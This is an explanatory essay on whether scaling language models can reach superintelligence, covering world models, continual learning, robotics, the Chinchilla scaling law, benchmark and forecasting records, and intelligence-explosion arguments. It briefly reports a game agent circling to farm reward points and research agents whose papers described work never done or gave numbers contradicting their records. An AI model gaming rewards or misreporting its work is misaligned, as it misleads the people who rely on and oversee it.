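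Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, even though V-JEPA 2 considered ten times as many candidates. V-JEPA 2 therefore evaluated about 150 times as many candidates per second, which is strong evidence that generating pixels is a wasteful way to plan. The comparison is weaker evidence about the quality of Cosmos's predictions, because Cosmos had fewer candidates to choose from. Meta's researchers, who built V-JEPA 2, also adapted Cosmos themselves, in what they believe was the first attempt to control a robot with it.

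LeCun's denial is too strong if a world model is just a rule for how states change, because Genie 3 does predict how a scene changes when the user moves, at least for a few minutes. Such systems may also be at an early stage. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's systems are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to OpenAI's 2019 language model. Improving them will take far more data, and the best kind is first-person video of ordinary tasks. Some startups now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

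Google and World Labs, unlike AMI Labs, have working systems to show, but even a good demonstration does not measure how well an agent can plan with the system.

### Learning without human examples

Silver studied under Sutton and later led reinforcement-learning research at DeepMind until 2026. His AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and beat the leading chess program Stockfish. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence in the same way.

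Investors have backed this idea heavily. Silver raised over $1 billion for his company, Ineffable Intelligence, in April 2026, and *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports a valuation of $5 billion. The company has chosen Google Cloud's newest Nvidia chips to build what it calls "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). But it has no product, and the evidence for its plan is Silver's earlier work on games.

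That evidence may not carry over to the rest of the world. AlphaZero had the exact rules of chess, so it could play as many games as its training needed and score each one correctly. No one has exact rules for running a hospital, and it is hard to say what counts as success. A badly chosen reward can also teach the wrong behavior. In an early OpenAI experiment, an agent steering a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A model trained on human text at least starts with some information about what people want from a race.

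If Silver succeeds, he will have shown that superintelligence doesn't require human text. Language models might still get there too.

Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Their main complaint about language models is that the weights stop changing after training. Updating the whole network after each new experience, the obvious fix, damages what it already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks it is "totally curable" with two changes to training, which he and Javed explain in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview.

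One is to learn a separate step size for every weight. The rule for changing weight wᵢ is then

wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ

where αᵢ is that weight's own step size and ∂L/∂wᵢ shows how the loss L responds to the weight. Suppose this slope is 2 for two weights. A weight with a step size of 0.1 changes by 0.2, while a weight with a step size of 0.0001 changes by only 0.0002. If most weights have tiny step sizes, a new lesson leaves most old knowledge alone. The hard part is learning which weights should move.

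The other change is continual backprop, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*. Backprop (short for backpropagation) is the standard way to work out how each weight should change. A network normally starts with random weights, which give training a variety of possible features to build on. Sutton says ordinary training gradually uses up this variety. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and training develops the ones that prove useful.

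Oak Lab has published part of its method, but no large-scale system that combines the parts. Sutton hopes to build one "in the next couple years". Javed says this will require training new models from scratch, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. He also expects results to get worse before they get better. He may be right, but that would make it hard for outsiders to judge from a few years of poor results whether the idea is wrong.

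Javed disagrees with language-model developers less than it first seems, because he has no objection to any amount of pretraining as long as learning continues afterwards. He accepts that Cursor, a programming tool, already does a limited kind of continual learning by updating its code-completion model with data from many users. But he wants a model that one person can teach something specific.

GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games show that a model with fixed weights can learn a good deal by keeping notes, but notes may not be enough for deeper changes. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

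V-JEPA 2 learns a model of its world and plans with it to control a robot arm, although Sutton also says in the interview that nobody in the field has yet built such a system. Javed immediately qualifies this to say that no system does it with abstractions it has discovered for itself, which is much easier to defend. V-JEPA 2 predicts only a fraction of a second ahead, a much shorter step than a person uses to plan a flight to another city, and people supplied the intermediate goals for its longest tasks.

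The interviewers pointed out that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to build the simulator and correct it whenever it differs from real driving conditions. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience, because the world is too large for engineers to describe in advance.

### Driverless cars and household robots

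LeCun often argues that if language models were close to human intelligence, we would already have robots that do housework and cars that drive themselves anywhere. AI systems pass difficult exams, but no robot can clear a dinner table as reliably as a ten-year-old.

The part about cars has become harder to defend. In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million miles found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Its cars still can't drive everywhere. California barred them from freeways that month after several drove into a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

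LeCun can fairly say that Waymo has needed far more driving than a human learner does. If a learner averages 30 miles an hour, 20 hours of practice is 600 miles, and Waymo's cars have driven about 450,000 times as far. Many of those miles were ordinary taxi rides and not all were necessary for learning, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

He would also expect failures like those on the freeway, because they involved unusual situations that most people would understand at once. But a language model could probably explain why patrol cars were holding back traffic. In this case the missing knowledge is available in text, and the difficulty is getting the car to use it in time.

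Transformer classifies Waymo's system as something other than a language model, so its success doesn't show that language models can drive. But Waymo did achieve good driving without a new architecture like LeCun's JEPA. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies a JEPA to driving, but no JEPA has a record on the road comparable to Waymo's.

Robots allow a closer comparison, because some of them are built on language models. A vision-language-action model starts from a network trained on text and images and learns to output movements. Zholus and colleagues tried two such models from 2025, π0-FAST and π0.5, on the same kind of arm as their JEPA:

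| | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick up and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

They warn that this was not a fair comparison. The JEPA received a picture of the goal, while the other models received written instructions, and their training also differed. Still, the models built on language models did best on the hardest task, which counts against the idea that starting from language is a dead end for robots. Researchers are also combining the approaches. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes earlier work that feeds a JEPA's video encodings into existing vision-language-action models.

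No one has built a reliable household robot yet, including the people building JEPAs, so the lack of one isn't evidence against language models alone. A shortage of data may explain much of the problem. RoboJEPA learned from 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions, which is less than half the time a four-year-old has spent awake, while language models learn from trillions of words. Hardware, cost and safety probably matter too.

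The oddest result in the table is π0.5's zero for lifting, because the model placed objects somewhere else 53 per cent of the time, which requires lifting them first. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the instructions in its robot training data rarely included the word "lift". If so, the model could make the movement, and the text it was trained on surely contained the word many thousands of times, but it had not learned to connect the two. That connection is close to what LeCun thinks language models lack, although a few hundred more labelled examples might be enough to teach it.

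## What scaling has delivered and how predictions about it fared

RoboJEPA's prediction error fell along a smooth curve as its training grew, and researchers had found similar curves for language models years earlier. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said companies love this kind of scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest. They know they will get something from a larger training run, whereas research may give them nothing. But the curves for language models predict the loss rather than the capabilities customers pay for.

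### The scaling law for language models

The best-known version comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They then fitted the final loss with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from using a network of limited size. A sets how large this term is, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as the network grows. B and b do the same for the extra loss from limited data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text. Hoffmann and colleagues expect it to match the entropy of natural text, which is the unpredictability that even a perfect predictor couldn't remove. For example,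 an author may write "big" or "large", and the earlier text often doesn't determine which.

The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a chart by reading the position and colour of each dot, and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors of the training runs instead of adding them up, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The two versions, with the 2022 constants unrounded, are

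2022: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Corrected: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann's team also built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion in all. The formulas give these losses for a model of that size and for one with ten times more parameters and data:

| | Chinchilla's size | Ten times more of both | Improvement | Floor (E) |
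|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 fit | 1.921 | 1.806 | 0.115 | 1.693 |
| Corrected fit | 1.974 | 1.886 | 0.088 | 1.817 |

Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times more computation. On the corrected fit, this increase lowers the loss by 4.4 per cent. Another hundredfold increase in computation would lower the loss by only 0.039 in absolute terms.

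The probability that the model typically assigns to the actual next token rises from 13.9 to 15.2 per cent, and no amount of scaling would raise it above 16.2 per cent. These small gains multiply over a passage, so the larger model would assign a typical passage of 1,000 tokens a probability about 10³⁸ times higher.

The correction also affects how developers should divide computation between model size and training data. The 2022 fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, although the paper's two other methods pointed to about 20. The corrected fit agrees with those methods, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the original guidance robust. The formula may still change, since *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different one that predicted the loss of larger models with about a third of the error on one set of training runs. A model ten times Chinchilla's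 size is about 40 times larger than any in the original fit, so the figures for it are extrapolated.

### From lower loss to new abilities

The decisive step in a proof, like the culprit's name in a detective novel, contributes almost nothing to the average loss, so a model could become much better at such steps while its loss barely changed.

Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps, so LeCun's formula for long answers, (1 − e)ⁿ, helps explain why abilities can seem to appear suddenly. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed about 60 per cent of the time. Someone who tested only the whole task would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump, even if the model's accuracy per step had improved steadily.

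The loss doesn't show how many such steps a task has, or which of them a model is getting better at. A researcher in 2022 who knew that a future model's loss would be 1.89 couldn't have worked out whether the model could prove theorems. The floor E isn't a human-level limit either, because a model that reached it would predict text far better than any person can.

### What developers have scaled since 2024

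The formula covers only pretraining. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) lists four drivers of recent progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, thinking time and the software that lets a model work as an agent. Thinking time means letting a model write out long reasoning before it answers, which uses more computation per question without changing the weights.

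Reinforcement learning can use a great deal of computation. Sutskever explained to Patel that, in the simplest form, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps towards a solution and learn nothing until something grades the result. He expects developers to make this more efficient with value functions, which estimate partway through whether an attempt is going well. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends.

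Scaling reinforcement learning takes more computers, but developers also have to keep deciding what the model should practise. In pretraining, Sutskever said, the answer to which data to use was "everything". For reinforcement learning, he hears that every company has teams producing new practice environments, and he suspects that they take ideas from the tests they want their models to look good on.

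This changes what "scaling alone" means. People who said in 2022 that more pretraining wouldn't be enough can point out that the best models of 2026 needed three other things, but that doesn't help those who said that neural networks trained in broadly this way would soon stop improving. Sutskever himself finds it unclear what counts as scaling. If developers find a better way to train with the same computers, he asked, "is this scaling or is it just using your resources?"

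### Proofs and programs

The clearest gains have been in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard problems whose answers a program can check. At the end of 2024 the best models solved 2 per cent of them, or 24 per cent counting OpenAI's o3, announced that December. Todd reports 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

AI systems then solved problems whose answers nobody knew. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) covers the AI's proof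 of the Unique Games Conjecture, about how closely a program can approximate the best answer to many hard problems. In November, AI resolved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that require a new insight, but the gap was small, at least in mathematics. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written, so this matters for whether scaling alone can produce superintelligence.

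For software, the usual measure is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which it succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

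These numbers are rough. Cotra, who now works at METR, gives a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The range is wide because the test contained few very long tasks and some of the human completion times were guesses. METR has since added longer tasks, but the title of its update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

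The same proportional increase in time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looks. This doesn't explain the growth in 2026, because tasks longer than 30 minutes do get steadily harder as their length increases.

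### Work that is difficult to check

Almost every task in that record has an answer that a program can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they doubt that success on verifiable tasks is a good guide to performance on open-ended ones.

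Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing for experiments and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

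The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A shortage of ideas wasn't the main problem, since the agents proposed directions close to the authors' own and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality. But they abandoned those directions after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised a paper, its agent usually added caveats rather than rethinking the study. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

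A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. But the experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI system's work. Both models are now out of date.

Other tests from the autumn of 2026 support the same conclusion. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine agents on writing research papers. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for a follow-up study and the conditions a good paper on it must meet. Each agent wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because they described work the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

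In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested these two leading models and four others on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

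These results are good evidence of a gap, but they don't yet show that the gap is growing. Testing that would require giving similar open-ended tasks to several generations of models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. Pass-or-fail grading can also hide improvement. If one agent met none of a scientist's conditions and its successor met all but one, both would fail.

The dividing line may also be in a slightly different place. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The result is checkable, because an agent can measure exactly how well a training technique works. Yet the best attempt achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing.

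*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports similarly mixed figures from OpenAI itself. The company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs trained models. Performance seems to depend on whether a model can check its work, and also on how much time and computing the check takes. A program can check a formal proof with little computing, while testing a new training technique requires a training run.

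### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever had offered an explanation for such a gap a year earlier, when he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that a model could pass very hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

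Sutskever accepts that people learn to see and move quickly because evolution gave them useful starting knowledge. He remembers that at the age of five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But our ancestors didn't write programs or do algebra, and people still learn these from few examples, so he infers that people also have a better way of learning. He thinks he knows roughly what it involves, but he wouldn't describe it publicly. He also acknowledged that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make people harder to match.

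So he didn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and he concluded that progress must again come mainly from research. The scaling law gives this some support, because a hundredfold increase in computation reduces loss only slightly, and each further increase reduces it less. But his claim hasn't had a clean test, because developers changed their methods as they scaled.

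The following year, models did better than the comparison with the first student suggests. No amount of practice on old competition problems prepares a model for a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to resolve for decades. GPT-6 Astra also learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical successful person needed. But the agents that did the engineering for a research paper and then misjudged what counts as a result were very much like the first student.

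Sutskever's argument is also about how models learn, and better results don't show that they learn more efficiently. The systems that proved those conjectures had trained on far more mathematics than any person could read. A model that needs a thousand times more practice than a person may still become superhuman if it can get that practice easily. This works in mathematics, where a program can generate and grade practice problems, but it is much less clear that it would work for tasks where nobody can grade the results quickly.

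### Two sceptical predictions from 2022

On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun gave an example of something he thought even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn from text: if you push a table, an object on it moves with it. He believed that no text explains this. In 2023, GPT-4 could answer such questions easily.

LeCun's prediction that models could never learn this fact from text failed, and he was probably also wrong about what the text contains. People may seldom state the fact, but they often write about knocking a table and spilling somebody's coffee. He was right, though, that the models' grasp of physics was unreliable, as GPT-4's answers about pulleys showed.

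Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The title was badly wrong as a forecast that progress was about to stall. Marcus also argued that scaling laws are only observations that may stop holding, and that the measures that improve with scale don't capture real comprehension. Those points are sound, since a falling loss doesn't show which abilities a model will gain.

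Marcus also wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic. He was partly right about what would be useful, since models now write and run programs, and some produce proofs for a proof checker. But the networks learned to use these tools through more training of broadly the same kind, which isn't what he expected. Todd also reports that in July 2025, Marcus called Eric Schmidt's forecast of the coming advances in mathematics "pure fantasy". Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict them.

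### What researchers and forecasters expected

Many researchers shared the sceptics' doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. Of those who answered the question, 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that more than 60 per cent thought a system would need symbolic methods to approach human-like reasoning.

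About 67 per cent of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in companies, and about a fifth were students. People chose whether to take part, so the 76 per cent figure may not represent AI researchers as a whole, and few respondents are likely to have seen the newest models inside the leading companies. The question was also ambiguous, because a respondent in early 2025 could have taken "current approaches" to mean pretraining alone or to include reinforcement learning. It gave no date for judging whether the answers were right.

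A survey like this shows what a group of informed people believed, and it is good evidence against any claim that the field agreed scaling was enough. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, because small changes in a question can change the answers a lot. In a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the typical respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 45 years. When the question was instead when machines would be able to do every job, the typical answer was about 122 years.

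Questions with dates are easier to score, and the results are mixed. The 2016 survey also asked about 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events about six years later and judged them "just right" overall. But in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem, which was about 28 years too late.

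Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast progress, was one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described.

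Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in its survey were mostly close to the actual results. The table compares some of these predictions, including one Cotra made in January 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (Epoch AI's survey) | 40.7% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld), end of 2025 | 60% (Epoch AI's survey) | 72.6% |
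| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April |
| Task length at 50% success, end of 2026 | 24 hours, probably 15 to 40 (Cotra) | About a work week by November |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he put many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages, overlooking that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20.

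People were also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked them for ranges that would contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right.

In these forecasts, people who extended the recent trend did better than people who expected it to slow down. Apart from revenue, most of the forecasts concern tests with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best, so they provide little evidence about open-ended work. Forecasters who expected no large effect on total economic output or employment by now were right.

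DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years and is "updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

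Both work for a company that sells AI, and Todd found such forecasts only slightly too optimistic. But neither of their forecasts is that scaling alone will be enough. If AGI arrived in 2028 with the help of one of the big ideas that Hassabis thinks may still be missing, both his date and the 76 per cent would be right.

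## Whether thinking can replace experiment and practice

AI has advanced fastest where a program can check answers quickly. Testing a new drug takes years, and a company may need as long to learn whether a strategy works. If a sufficiently intelligent system could predict such results, or learn what it needs from a few trials, more intelligence alone might be enough for superintelligence in almost every field. Otherwise progress will depend on how long the trials take.

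### Learning a lot from a little

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). He reasoned that designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The argument works best if design is mostly thinking, because having to build and test each prototype would limit how fast designs could improve.

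Good (1962) had already described a similar process, with education as an extra step. People would build a machine with the potential of a "baby Newton", educate it, and then ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. The machine would therefore start from knowledge that people had already gathered.

The philosopher David Thorstad lists Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* among the detailed defences of this idea. Bostrom imagines a mind like a person's that runs 10,000 times faster and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A teacup falling from a table would seem to take about an hour to reach the floor, and a week-long experiment would seem to last nearly 200 years. Bostrom expects such a mind to prefer working with digital objects, which respond faster.

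Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the boldest claim about how much can be learned from little data. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. After about seven weeks, people have received half a megabyte, which seems to be a picture of a world with different physics. Another picture arrives every ten years. Physicists work out theories in between, and by the fifth picture their equations predict almost exactly what arrives.

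Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that each additional bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Even within that limit, 20 bits are enough to pick out one possibility from a million.

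A stricter limit, which Yudkowsky also mentions, is that data help answer a question only if they would differ depending on the answer. At 30 frames a second, an apple that starts from rest in the first frame has fallen about 5 millimetres by the second and 22 by the third. If the camera can resolve a millimetre, these frames give the apple's acceleration to within about 20 per cent. But gravity weakens by only three parts in ten million for every metre of height, and general relativity's corrections to Newtonian gravity near the Earth's surface are around one part in a billion. The superintelligence could include general relativity among its hypotheses, but these effects are too small for the video to give it any reason to rank the theory higher.

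Einstein needed very few new experiments, but he had other people's measurements. In 1915 he checked his theory against a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had found by comparing observations going back to the seventeenth century.

The laws of physics are also an unusually favourable case because they are short. Two people's genomes differ at around four million places, and reasoning cannot reveal which variants a patient has without a sample. Genewein and colleagues suggest that because today's systems learn mainly from existing human concepts, they may be unable to form new ones from raw data the way the physicists in the story do.

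### A mind and its surroundings

François Chollet, who later created the ARC tests, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence can't explode because it doesn't reside in the brain alone. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) quotes the essay passage by passage. Chollet doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. He also argues that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and that people with exceptional IQs today don't have exceptional power over their circumstances. He concludes that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence".

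Yudkowsky agrees that any mind needs some experience to deal with a particular problem, but he argues that it may not need much. If an AI took three days to learn to control an octopus's body, he thinks the delay would hardly matter. AlphaGo Zero took three days to get from random play to far beyond the best human Go players. He also thinks that differences among people are a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same design, and that the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket didn't show that people couldn't build one.

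This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence can't go much further, but it doesn't establish that the necessary experience is small. Yudkowsky does offer one rough estimate. If AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but their computers stayed the same, he would expect progress to speed up perhaps 50 times. If w is the share of research time that goes on waiting for things nobody can hurry, and the steps happen one after another, then

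speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/1000)

For this to equal 50, w must be about 2 per cent. If waiting took up 20 per cent of the time, no increase in thinking speed could make research more than five times faster. Yudkowsky expects the fast researchers to choose smaller experiments, which would reduce the waiting, but that only works when a small experiment can answer the question. Genewein and colleagues expect even purely digital researchers to need to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

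### What a learner has to assume

Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Suppose a learner sees a pattern in a sequence of heads and tails and guesses that it will continue. For every possible sequence in which the pattern continues, there is another in which it breaks, so if all sequences are weighted equally, the learner is right exactly half the time. The same is true of a learner using any other rule.

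Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorem to argue against the goal of artificial general intelligence. They say a system with finite energy can't be good at an infinite range of tasks, because each task would get almost none of the energy. They expect a specialist to beat a generalist at any given task, and they don't want the same AI to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry. They also argue that people aren't general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is great at chess only by human standards, since programs that are fairly easy to write can beat him.

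Hassabis objected to LeCun's view in December 2025, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means performing well in every computable environment, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. To Hassabis, a general intelligence can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks the human brain can do this. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

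That is true, but almost all of the problems in the theorem consist of noise that nobody has any reason to predict. For problems with some regularity, generality can be very cheap. Yudkowsky's example is a rule due to Laplace for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives

P(heads next) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Suppose a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 typical tosses, a specialist predictor set to this probability from the start has a total prediction loss of about 841 bits. Laplace's rule, which starts with no information about the bias, does almost as well, with a loss of about 846 bits. It would also do well on a coin with any other bias, where the specialist might do very badly.

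The argument about energy has a different weakness. It assumes that a system must prepare for every task in advance, but a fast learner could wait for a task to arrive and then devote all its resources to it. Goldfeder and colleagues seem to want such a learner. They propose measuring AI by how quickly it acquires new skills, and their target is a system that can learn to beat people at anything people do. Apart from the word "general", that target is close to what Hassabis describes.

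The theorem still shows that a learner needs assumptions that suit its world. People inherit some of theirs from evolution, and a language model gets many from its training text. A learner without suitable assumptions needs more data to compensate.

### AlphaZero and AlphaFold

AlphaZero could produce its own data because it had the exact rules of chess. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours.

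AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had measured and deposited in a public archive since 1971, because it couldn't learn by playing against itself. Measuring one shape could take months or years.

In his 2017 reply, Yudkowsky asked whether Chollet really thought a superhuman AI couldn't solve protein folding. Three years later, an AI that was superhuman only at predicting protein shapes largely solved that prediction problem. Yudkowsky was right that the problem would be solved, but the system that solved it learned from half a century of measurements.

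Physicists know the laws that govern the atoms in a protein, so in principle a computer could work out the protein's shape without any measurements. But a simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond would take about a trillion steps. It is usually easier to make the protein and measure it. The experiment here replaces an impractically long calculation, and better algorithms or more computing power could eventually make the experiment unnecessary.

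AlphaFold also made the measurements it learned from much more valuable. It has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, over 1,000 for every shape in its training data. Many of these predictions are accurate enough that a laboratory doesn't have to measure the shape itself. So thinking replaced many experiments, but only after scientists had done enough others to show how a protein's sequence and shape are related.

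### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats intelligence as one input among several. A farmer with plenty of workers and little land gains almost nothing from another worker. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes asking in the same way about the "marginal returns to intelligence", and he lists five things that can limit them:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow only so fast, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
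- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much better than people already do.
- People impose constraints, such as laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws set limits, for example on how fast a signal can travel.

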